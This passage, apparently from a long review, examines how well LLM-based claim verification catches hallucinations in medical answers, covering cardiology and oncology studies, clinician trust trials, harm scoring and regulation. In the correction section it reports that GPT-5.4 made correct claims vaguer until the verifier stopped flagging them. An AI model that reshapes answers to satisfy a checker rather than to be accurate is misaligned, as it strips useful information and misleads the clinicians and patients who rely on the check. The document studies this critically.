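| True hallucination | 284 | The claim contradicts the guideline. |
| Verifier error | 235 | The claim agrees with the guideline. |
| Other source | 50 | Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it. |
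| Other version | 37 | The claim follows a different version of the guideline. |

The same claim can appear several times in this count, once for each search and run that flagged it. The 606 refutations came from 160 distinct claims, 59 of which were hallucinations.

Precision was between 44.7% and 50.6%, depending on the search, so counting everything the verifier flagged as a hallucination would give about twice the number of real hallucinations it found.

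The true precision may be somewhat higher. The internist reviewed the 62 distinct claims the researchers had labelled hallucinations and reclassified three. The study doesn't describe a similar review of the supposed verifier errors, so the internist's corrections could only lower the precision. A doctor might also count a claim from the wrong version of a guideline as an error, which would raise the overall figure from 47% to 53%.

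Most of the 59 hallucinations were nearly correct. Twenty-five gave a wrong number, such as a threshold or a dose. Another 14 changed the strength or direction of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended", and 8 gave the wrong official grade for a recommendation or its evidence. Six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients, and six cited a part of the guideline that didn't contain the claim.

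### Smaller passages and narrower searches

One of the four searches used 525 large passages, which kept most tables whole. The other three used 1,035 smaller passages, with a separate one for each recommendation. Two of those three also had a filter that limited the search to the right guideline, or to the right section of it.

| Search | Claims flagged | True hallucinations | Precision | Distinct hallucinations caught (of 59) |
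|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Small passages, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Small passages, right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Small passages with the section filter did best on every measure of accuracy, but a six-percentage-point difference between two groups of about 150 claims could easily be chance. The filter also relied on a label showing which section each question came from. Masimov and colleagues compare this to a clinician asking about a known section, but many questions don't come with that information, and a system that selected the wrong section would exclude the evidence it needed.

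Some searches caught hallucinations that others missed. All four searches caught the same 31 hallucinations, while only one search caught each of another 13. When all four searches led to a flag, the claim was a hallucination 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did. Agreement between searches therefore helps identify hallucinations, but it is a weak reason to rewrite a claim automatically.

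### Three runs instead of one

On average, a single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 known hallucinations, depending on the search. The three runs together caught 71% to 80%. This is close to what three independent attempts would achieve, since 1 − (1 − 0.412)³ = 80%. With the best search, all three runs flagged only 6 of the 47 hallucinations caught.

Masimov and colleagues attribute this instability to randomness in the models. Each run also began with a new answer, so the instability does not necessarily mean that the verifier judged the same text inconsistently. If GPT-5.4 made an error in only one of its three answers, the verifier could catch it only in that run. Recall here therefore partly measures how often GPT-5.4 repeated an error.

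Verdicts alone seem to vary less than this when the inputs are identical. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each, deciding whether an AI agent had admitted that its work was incomplete. It gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). It compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each and gave the same verdict all ten times for 80% of pairs, even with its randomness setting at zero. GPT-4.1 mini is a weaker model, so its verdicts may vary more. Still, the new answers probably explain much of the difference between runs.

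A doctor reads only one answer. Generating and checking two more may reveal errors in those two without catching an error in the one the doctor reads. Masimov and colleagues recommend three runs where recall matters, at a cost of about five cents per question. But to check a particular answer more thoroughly, a system would have to verify that answer's claims again.

*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check entries in a database of cancer mutations. The model checked each entry three times against the article it cited, and flagged the entry if any verdict differed from what the database recorded. By reviewing only the flagged entries, less than 20% of the content, editors would catch over half of the errors.

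More votes make a verdict more stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 votes, on average, for the majority to match the majority of 50 votes with 95% probability. But if the verifier reliably accepts a wrong threshold, all 11 votes will be wrong.

### When correction makes the answer worse

A false alarm lowers an answer's score, but it changes what the patient reads only if the system also rewrites the answer. In that case, the writing model has to "fix" a correct claim that was flagged as wrong. The following table shows what happened to the distinct claims in the cardiology study.

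| Outcome | True hallucinations (59) | Correct claims refuted by mistake (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between searches or runs | 2 | 5 |

The process fixed 38 errors and turned 15 correct claims into errors. Weakening a claim is safer but can remove useful information. GPT-5.4 did this to 11 of the 18 distinct claims that only another source supported, making them vaguer until the verifier stopped flagging them.

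The correction rounds ended with no refuted claims in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the search, but those answers could still contain errors the verifier missed. Across all the final answers, the verifier still refuted 76 claims, of which 49 were real errors and 27 were false alarms. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%).

This figure probably understates the harm from correction, because it includes only claims that the verifier still refuted at the end. Masimov and colleagues mention 44 cases of harm elsewhere, and the verifier presumably accepted many of the cases missing from this figure after the rewrite. GPT-5.4, acting as a second verifier, would not have flagged 45.5% of the 44 claims, so better verdicts could have prevented some of the harm.

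*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) supports the idea that false alarms cause much of the trouble. The researchers told five models whether their first answer was right, but not what the right answer was. The models then kept 97% to 99.9% of their correct answers. Their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than when they had to judge their own answers, largely because they rarely changed correct ones.

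Repeated revision without outside help seems to achieve little. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026), GPT-4o reviewed its answers to multiple-choice questions up to ten times. Accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% on MedQA but fell from 70.8% to 69.0% on PubMedQA.

A system can also refer claims it can't settle to a person. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that extracts symptoms of bowel cancer from clinical notes. The system flagged 367 of 4,033 claims for a second look, and 226 of these kept their original label. Another 59 were still switching between labels after five rounds, so the system passed them to a human reviewer.

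### How much hallucination the process removed

The process reduced hallucinated claims by 83%, from 284 to 49. Masimov and colleagues conclude that it reduced hallucinated content by roughly an order of magnitude, from 284 to 32, but they compare 284 claims with the 32 answers that contained the 49 remaining errors.

Neither number includes wrong claims that the verifier accepted. To estimate how many there were, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts and found five errors. The sample deliberately included 11 claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so it would have missed about 452 errors (95 to 963).

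The study doesn't combine this estimate with the 284 hallucinations that the verifier caught. Doing so gives a rough figure for recall across all errors:

recall = 284 ÷ (284 + 452) = 39%

Recall could be anywhere from 23% to 75%, based on the ends of the confidence interval. The 39% figure falls within the range for a single run by coincidence, because that range covers only the 59 hallucinations that at least one search had found. The verifier probably missed more errors than it caught, which changes the overall reduction considerably.

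| What is counted | Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published comparison | 284 claims | 32 answers | 89% |
| Errors the verifier flagged | 284 claims | 49 claims | 83% |
| All errors, including estimated misses | 736 claims | 501 claims | 32% |

The range in the last row, 19% to 62%, is also calculated from the study's figures and is not a published result. The calculation assumes that the missed errors stayed in the answers, and it leaves out any new errors that the verifier accepted after a rewrite.

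A similar calculation gives the share of answers affected. There were 14,274 ÷ 1,920 = 7.4 accepted claims per answer. If errors were independent, the chance that an answer contained at least one missed error would be

1 − (1 − 0.032)^7.4 = 21%,

with a range of 5% to 40%. Errors probably cluster in the harder questions, which would lower this figure. The 49 known errors were spread over 32 answers, and if the missed ones clustered in the same way, they would affect about 15% of answers. Both estimates are far above the 1.7% of final answers that the study counts as containing a genuine error.

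These calculations depend on five wrong claims and one reviewer. The internist saw only claims that the verifier had labelled supported. Undecided claims also stay in the answer, and nobody measured how many were wrong.

The missed errors were also fairly small. Two answers defined a type of fast heart rhythm as at least 175 beats a minute instead of 170. Another excluded 130 from a blood pressure target that should have included it, and a fourth claim overstated the grade of a recommendation. The fifth, which made too many patients eligible for exercise, could matter more. The share of answers that are dangerous may therefore be smaller than the one in five that contain an error.

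### The earlier study in oncology

Masimov and colleagues built on a system for cancer questions described in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026). In that system, GPT-4o wrote answers from guideline passages, split them into claims, and labeled each claim true or false using seven newly retrieved passages. It rewrote the claims it had labeled false up to three times, then put the corrected claims back into the answer. It could also use the question when checking claims, so it didn't label a patient's details false just because they weren't in a guideline.

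Medical experts evaluated 215 answers from four sets of questions. The researchers had used the first set to choose the system's instructions.

| | Prostate cancer, used for tuning | Prostate and breast cancer | Hospital cancer cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Recall | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Precision | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
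| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

On the three sets not used for tuning, the system caught about half of the errors, and most of its flags were right. Precision was much higher than in the cardiology study, perhaps partly because the answers were based on the guidelines from the start. But the studies also used different models and definitions of an error, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

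The largest gain came from the hospital cases, which doctors had discussed at a tumour board (a meeting of cancer specialists). Correction improved 20 of the 40 answers and made three worse. One scientist, supervised by the physician who had written the system's instructions, judged these answers, whereas four physicians independently rated the second set. The size of this gain is uncertain because the study's 2025 preprint reports improvement in 40% of 80 hospital cases.

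The abstract also gives a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, which comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 25% of hallucinations in the hospital cases.

In the oncology evaluation, experts checked the verdict on every claim in the 215 answers, including accepted claims, and recorded whether correction had made anything worse. Masimov and colleagues describe the evaluation as a sample that didn't measure harm from correction, which understates what it covered. The results depended heavily on the model. On the tuning questions, Llama 3 70B turned half of the claims it had wrongly flagged into false ones. The medical model OpenBioLLM improved 4% of answers and made 10% worse.

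But the study couldn't show how much the results would vary if the system answered the same questions again. Its verifier had only two labels, so the results don't separate claims that the guidelines contradicted from those they didn't mention. The number of errors was also small, with hallucinations and inaccuracies making up about 3% of the 404 claims in the second set, or roughly a dozen.

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its answer is simpler than checking and correcting claims, and it sometimes worked better. Vladika and colleagues also used a benchmark on which GPT-4o scores answers against a list of criteria. Checking and correcting claims raised GPT-4o's own score from 25.4 to 26.5, while criticising and rewriting raised it to 28.3. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, checking claims added 4.4 points and rewriting added only 0.8. A model can score higher on this benchmark by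 adding relevant information without removing any errors, so these results are weak evidence about whether either method reduces hallucinations.

### What a stronger verifier might change

In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 rechecked all 606 flagged claims and 300 accepted ones, using the same passages. It agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on 74.2% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.505, which is usually considered moderate agreement.

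GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the researchers considered correct. It disputed 11 of the 300 accepted claims. The internist found that 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 claims that GPT-5.4 had accepted.

Flagging a claim only when both verifiers reject it would stop none of the five missed errors, not four as Masimov and colleagues suggest, because GPT-4.1 mini had accepted all five. To stop any of them, the system would have to flag a claim when either verifier rejects it. GPT-5.4 rejected three of the five and was undecided about another, but the sample contained far more disputed claims than a random one would. Adjusting for this lowers the share of missed errors that GPT-5.4 would reject to about a third.

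Extending these results to all the accepted claims gives rough estimates for comparing four rules. The study doesn't report these estimates, and those that involve GPT-5.4 rejecting accepted claims are based on just 11 disputed claims.

| A claim is flagged if | Claims flagged | True errors among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini rejects it | 606 | 284 | 47% | 39% |
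| GPT-5.4 rejects it | about 910 | about 380 | 42% | 51% |
| Both reject it | 383 | 234 | 61% | 32% |
| Either rejects it | about 1,130 | about 430 | 38% | 58% |

The stronger model would catch more errors but wouldn't raise fewer false alarms. A system could combine the rules by rewriting a claim only if both models reject it and asking a person to check it if only one does. GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, so it may have accepted some of its own mistakes. A model from another company might do better as the second verifier.

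*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) used two such models to check answers to patients' questions about pancreatic cancer. It counted a claim as wrong only if both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with web search, flagged it. On 100 manually reviewed answers, the false positive rate was 5.8% and the false negative rate was 3.2%. These rates would be consistent with four false positives among 69 answers without errors and one false negative among 31 answers with errors.

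This result is much better than the one in cardiology, but the test was easier. Half of the answers came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that made crude mistakes, such as describing a chemotherapy drug as a targeted therapy. If the rates refer to whole answers, an answer with several errors would also count as caught when only one of them was found.

The results were much worse in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group that includes developers of MedScore. Clinicians had marked false statements in open-ended answers about mental health and pregnancy care. Six verifiers then checked the answers' claims against passages from a collection of 30.3 million. On a subset that other clinicians had double-checked, GPT-5.4 caught only 25.6% of the errors, while the older and much smaller Mistral Small 3 caught 34.9%.

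These percentages are consistent with 22 and 30 out of 86 errors, so the smaller model's lead is only about eight errors and may be partly due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 examined the verifiers' explanations and found no faults in 89% of GPT-5.4's and 64% of Mistral's.

Huang and colleagues also tried other ways to improve the results. GPT-5.4 used eight times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model processes) at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its recall stayed at 25.6%. Searching Google instead of the fixed collection lowered recall to 17.4%. Medical training doubled recall from 8.1% for Gemma 3 to 16.3% for MedGemma, still below GPT-5.4's. The biggest improvement came from also flagging claims with missing or conflicting evidence, which raised GPT-5.4's recall to 55.8% but lowered its precision from 56.4% to 47.1%.

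The researchers conclude that these failures are fundamental to checking claims against retrieved evidence. That seems too strong for a study of two medical specialties, especially since the verifiers had poor evidence. Only 14.5% of the best retriever's passages met all the study's quality criteria, such as covering the right patients and clearly supporting or contradicting the claim. In the cardiology study, where the right guideline was always available, GPT-5.4's estimated recall was about twice as high, though differences in the questions and errors may explain some of the gap.

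For near misses like those in cardiology, a simpler tool might help more than a larger model. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a program comparing numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five errors that the internist found. The program would need the right passage, and it would be less reliable when the answer and the source express a dose differently. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a claim gives an adult ibuprofen dose of 400 mg, but the passage gives 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The numbers don't match, yet 400 mg is within that range for anyone weighing 40 to 80 kg.

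## What this means for using models in evidence-based medicine

When a checker misses an error, the doctor or patient reading the answer has to notice it. In the cardiology study, the verifier probably missed more than half of all errors, even though it had the right guidelines. Several experiments have tested how well people notice such errors.

### Trusting an answer and catching its errors

A claim-by-claim check can also affect how much clinicians trust an answer, if the software links each claim to the guideline passage behind it. Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, tested this display in a randomised trial on cancer treatment, in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings. The display raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%, a much larger effect than that of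 more traditional ways of explaining a recommendation.

More trust helps patients only if clinicians place it in correct recommendations. Suppose that 90 out of 100 recommendations are correct, and that the display raises trust in correct and incorrect ones equally. Clinicians would then trust about 60 correct recommendations instead of 24, but also about 7 incorrect ones instead of 3. A display that improved detection would raise trust in correct recommendations and lower it in incorrect ones. The headline result doesn't separate correct recommendations from incorrect ones, so it can't show whether clinicians got better at spotting mistakes.

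Researchers have to plant errors to measure whether doctors detect them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases with optional access to GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberately inserted, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, so such training doesn't fully protect doctors.

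### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Citations are supposed to help doctors catch such errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from a retrieval system called CORA and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

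Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on what they thought of its citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
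| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage about the right drug and disease may have been enough to persuade them, and it can also be enough for an automatic verifier to accept a wrong answer.

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have rated its citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look may explain part of the overall gain.

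An outdated textbook can support a wrong answer, although Chanda and colleagues argue that no source truly could. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that physicians would rate the text and not its reputation, but this left the physicians no easy way to notice that a source was outdated. In practice, a doctor who sees that a recommendation comes from an old edition has a reason to doubt it.

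### Patients who check for themselves

People without medical training may do better with search results than these physicians did with citations. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 American adults to rate the accuracy of answers to general questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Some answers were true, and others contained minor or major hallucinations. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third ran its own searches.

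Both groups with search results rated the hallucinated answers lower than the first group did. Only the people who searched for themselves also rated true answers higher, and they were more confident in their judgements.

These results are compatible with the CORA study because the evidence came from different places. Google's results answered the question regardless of what the model had written. CORA showed the passages its model had used for its answer, and those are more likely to agree with the answer. This suggests readers should search the web for the question themselves instead of opening only the links an answer provides. But the questions in the experiment came from a benchmark of common misconceptions, and a web search probably corrects those more easily than it settles whether a drug suits a particular patient.

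A patient could also ask the model to check its own answer. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) invented a 23-year-old woman who takes capsules for acne and thinks she may be pregnant. GPT-4o first advised her to name the medicine. It was isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. GPT-4o then answered her question and checked its own answer in 42 seconds. Three pharmacists took an average of 18 minutes each to do the same check.

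GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on 86% of the claims but missed the most important problem, even though Ryan and colleagues had told it to look for contradictions. The answer first recommended stopping isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, then at the end recommended stopping immediately, as the pharmacists would have. A patient who followed the first instruction could have kept taking the drug for days.

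The same model judged 20 separate medical statements, such as "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness and drowsiness", and agreed with the pharmacists on all of them. The test was small, with one patient's case and 20 statements, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, the contrast between the case and the separate statements fits the pattern in longer answers, where the error often lies in how the statements relate to each other.

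### What users report

Surveys of people who use these tools at work show less concern. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2024 survey of 75 people, 70 of whom completed the questionnaire. The paper calls it a survey of clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 were physicians. Another 29 were medical researchers, and most of the rest were data analysts or engineers.

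Forty respondents used AI tools daily, and 37 had come across hallucinations. Most rated the effect of hallucinations as low or moderate, and only seven rated it as high or very high. Fifty-one said they dealt with hallucinations by comparing answers with other sources.

This is only partly reassuring, because people can report only the hallucinations they noticed. The physicians who gave up correct answers in the CORA study never learned they had done so, and might have said in a survey that the tool served them well. The sample is also too small and too mixed to estimate how often doctors in general encounter hallucinations.

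### How little testing happens in clinics

Field tests would show what happens when a busy doctor uses a tool on real patients, but they are rare. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues) reviews 157 studies of health-care systems that retrieve evidence before answering, based on a search that ran until May 2026.

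| What the study reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation by people | 94 | 59.9% |
| A separate test of the retriever | 47 | 29.9% |
| A formal safety evaluation | 45 | 28.7% |
| Whether answers were faithful to the evidence | 41 | 26.1% |
| A detailed check of the evidence, such as claim by claim | 22 | 14.0% |
| A test in a clinical workflow, a prospective test or actual deployment | 17 | 10.8% |

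Of the 94 studies with human evaluators, only 26 reported how closely the evaluators agreed. Since doctors often disagree about what counts as a hallucination, readers have little basis for judging how reliable the ratings in the other 68 are.

Tests outside clinics can also measure only part of an answer's quality. Chanda and colleagues gave CORA open-ended questions based on recent case reports, and a grading model counted an answer as correct if it named the published diagnosis. On questions where CORA found enough evidence, it got 80.5% right with GPT-5 writing the answers, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

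A diagnostic accuracy score measures whether the diagnosis is correct, not whether each sentence of an explanation is. A system that named the right disease could give a wrong dose or a false reason for a test in its explanation without losing a point.

### When the patient's record contains a model's guess

Checking an answer against the patient's record works only if the record is right, and models now write parts of it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) describes how a harmless remark can become a suspected illness. A doctor might write that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, only because the patient keeps asking about it. A model summarising the note may then list the cancer's return as a possibility the doctors are considering.

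The study used the records of 300 hospital admissions. One model rewrote a passage in a record and added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else, worded as a possibility. A second model then read the whole record and summarised the hospital stay.

The second model's summary carried the added diagnosis forward in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it does not. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When they included the diagnosis, the summaries almost always presented it as possible rather than confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality didn't change detectably, so a hospital that monitored only those measures would have missed the error.

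A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven would probably have led to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers planted these errors in records that predate language models, and used freely downloadable models, so the rates don't show how often this happens in hospitals today.

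A checker that treats the record as the truth would find the suspected illness there and mark the claim as supported, even if a model had written the note. If hospitals labelled the notes that models wrote, a checker could look for the illness in test results or clinicians' notes, and leave the claim undecided if it found no sign of it.

### Counting harm instead of errors

A plain factuality score treats a wrong side effect and a dangerous recommendation alike. The obvious remedy is to give each claim a weight w for the harm it could do:

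weighted score = sum of w for supported claims ÷ sum of w for all claims

In the ten-claim version of the flecainide answer, only the recommendation is wrong, so the answer scores 90% if all claims have equal weight. If the recommendation has a weight of 10 and each other claim has a weight of 1, the answer scores 9 ÷ 19 = 47%. With the same weights, an answer with the right recommendation and one wrong side effect would score 18 ÷ 19 = 95%. The hard part is deciding which claims deserve a high weight.

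Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, avoids expert judgement by counting risky wording. The score adds up weights for phrases in six groups, which include instructions to start or stop a treatment, doses, warnings against a drug and signs of overconfidence. It then adjusts for length:

risk score = sum of weights of the phrases found ÷ (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

This score would fail on the flecainide answer. "It is a sensible choice" contains no obvious command, so the answer might score 0 unless flecainide itself was on the list of high-risk drugs. The correct advice, "Don't take flecainide after a heart attack", warns against a drug. If that phrase had a weight of 2 and the sentence had nine tokens, it would score 2 ÷ (1 + ln 10) = 0.61, making the safe answer look riskier than the dangerous one.

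Doshi offers the score only for comparing models and says it doesn't detect hallucinations or judge correctness. The main tests used three small FLAN-T5 models that are long out of date. The score might help to choose which answers a doctor should read first, since instructions to patients deserve more attention than background facts, but it can't replace the doctor's reading.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. For each case, they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and specialists rated how much good or harm each would do. The specialists gave 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions. An AI system loses more points for a severe error than for a mild one, and it also loses points for leaving out something the patient needs.

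Recommendations from 20 prominent models and four clinical search tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so checking only the claims in an answer would miss them.

For comparison, an imaginary adviser who always recommended doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system was safer. These figures describe what could happen if somebody followed the advice exactly. No patient did, and a doctor might have rejected the worst advice.

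This kind of scoring seems much more useful than counting phrases, but it is expensive because specialists have to rate the possible actions in advance. That requirement also means a hospital can use it to compare systems before buying one, but not to score an answer to a new question.

### Three uses and what each needs

Some uses are much easier to check than others. The table compares three uses, and its costs are rough estimates based on studies of similar tasks.

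| Use | What to verify | Who should do it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting a current guideline | Wording, edition, patient group and strength of the recommendation | A program for the wording, the doctor for the rest | Seconds for the program, a few minutes for the doctor |
| Summarising trials | Patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and results, and whether any trials are missing | Somebody trained to appraise trials | Up to 20 minutes per claim, plus a separate literature search |
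| Advising one patient | All of the above, the facts about the patient, unstated assumptions and missing warnings | A clinician responsible for the patient | Perhaps 20 minutes for a short answer, and more for a complicated patient |

When a model quotes a guideline, a program can instantly confirm the wording, and a doctor who opens the guideline to the right page can quickly see whether the quotation supports the whole claim.

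The guideline's edition needs a separate check, because an accurate quotation can come from a withdrawn edition. In the cardiology study, some of the flagged claims followed a different version of the guideline. The easiest protection is to keep the collection current. Somebody has to record each guideline's date and issuing body, remove editions when new ones replace them, and make the software show the date beside every quotation. This work is routine, but a better retriever or verifier can't replace it, because neither can detect a newer edition that isn't in the collection.

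Models may already summarise trials more faithfully than people do. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports that model-written scientific summaries of prostate cancer research were 88.9% faithful to their sources, compared with 61.6% for plain-language summaries by human experts. The comparison is not fair, because the experts had summarised different papers for a different audience and may have added background that was true but not in the source. The three human checkers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.43), so even faithfulness to a source is hard to judge reliably.

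A faithful summary can still mislead if it leaves out a trial. A summary of every study that measured extra heartbeats would make flecainide look excellent, even if every sentence in it were correct. The person checking the summary therefore needs to see whether the trials measured the outcome patients care about, and to search separately for other trials.

Advice about a single patient is the hardest use to check, and the question itself can make the answer worse. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how often 21 models repeated harmful suggestions that came from a clinician's own reasoning. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful suggestions and 25.9% of those that could kill the patient. A doctor who wrongly plans to start flecainide, and says so in the question, may get the same mistake back in a well-written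 answer. Asking for options before mentioning a preference should reduce this risk.

Filtering out suggestions that a model didn't repeat consistently also helped, reducing the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32.1% to 5.3% on average. But this filter can't remove mistakes that a model repeats every time.

*Decide less, communicate more* argues that medical fact-checking should be an interactive exchange instead of a process that ends in a verdict, partly because people's claims leave much unsaid. For the flecainide question, a useful tool would first ask what the doctor hopes to achieve. The relevant evidence for "fewer extra beats" is different from that for "a longer life", and the doctor might notice the difference between these goals before any search begins.

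### When a tool should decline to answer

A tool can also avoid errors by abstaining when its evidence is too weak. After each search, CORA used a model to check whether the passages were sufficient. If they were not, the model listed what was missing and searched again, for up to three searches in total. CORA found sufficient evidence for only 45.5% of the 4,855 exam-style questions and 43.8% of the 998 questions based on recent case reports.

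Chanda and colleagues left the other questions out of their comparisons, so the accuracy figures cover only the questions CORA was best equipped to answer. A version that abstained on the rest would have left more than half of the questions unanswered. Doctors would probably stop consulting a tool like that and might turn to a general chatbot that answers everything.

Giving no answer can also harm patients, as the imaginary adviser who always did nothing shows. The harm is smaller when the tool explains why it can't answer. For example, CORA could send its note about missing information to the doctor as well as to the search program. The note might read, "I found trials of this drug's effect on heartbeats but none on survival." The doctor would then know what to look up, and in the flecainide case the note would identify the missing step in the argument.

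### What the law asks for

Whether software is regulated as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from this regulation. Among other conditions, the software must be for health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

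Displaying citations is an obvious way to let physicians review the basis for a model's answer. The CORA study casts doubt on whether such review is enough, because the physicians did review the basis for each answer and some gave up correct answers as a result. A developer could apply a stricter test by planting errors and measuring whether typical users can tell a sound basis from an unsound one.

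The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. However, a company can say that its general chatbot isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, even if many people use it that way. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also relies on the intended purpose. It places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. Neither law sets a maximum rate of hallucinations. It would be hard to write a meaningful limit because measured rates depend so much on the splitter, the verifier and the definition of hallucination.

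### Using models now or waiting for better evidence

The main argument for using these tools now is that doctors also make many mistakes without them. It would be inconsistent to reject a tool for its errors without counting the doctors' errors too. The physicians in the CORA study got 29% of the questions wrong on their own. In a test described in Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026), cancer specialists caught an average of 47.8% of the errors planted in simulated discharge summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 97.8%.

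Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians. Those who could use GPT-5.4 or any tool they liked wrote better treatment plans than those limited to conventional resources. They still did worse than many AI systems alone, partly because they left out good suggestions the model had made. Doctors can therefore trust a model too little as well as too much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes reviews that pool many such studies and find that doctors do better on average on several measures of diagnosis when they use a language model. The size of the benefit varies, and the risk of bias is substantial.

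Waiting may not be realistic either. According to *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, the share of American physicians who use AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026. These figures include tools for paperwork and scheduling, but they suggest that some doctors will use an unapproved tool if their hospital hasn't approved one.

The best argument for waiting comes from CAST, in which drugs improved a measurement but increased deaths. The evidence for medical AI is also mostly about a measurement, accuracy on written cases. That accuracy has improved a great deal, and it is reasonable to expect better care as a result, but few studies have followed patients to check. A tool that corrects five wrong answers for every right answer it makes wrong could still do harm overall if the errors it introduced were the dangerous ones. No single doctor would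 notice, for the same reason that no single cardiologist noticed the extra deaths from the drugs.

One model's mistakes can also spread further than one doctor's. If a popular tool recommends the wrong drug after a heart attack, thousands of doctors may see that advice in the same week, with the same convincing citation. A colleague who gives a second opinion may have consulted the same tool.

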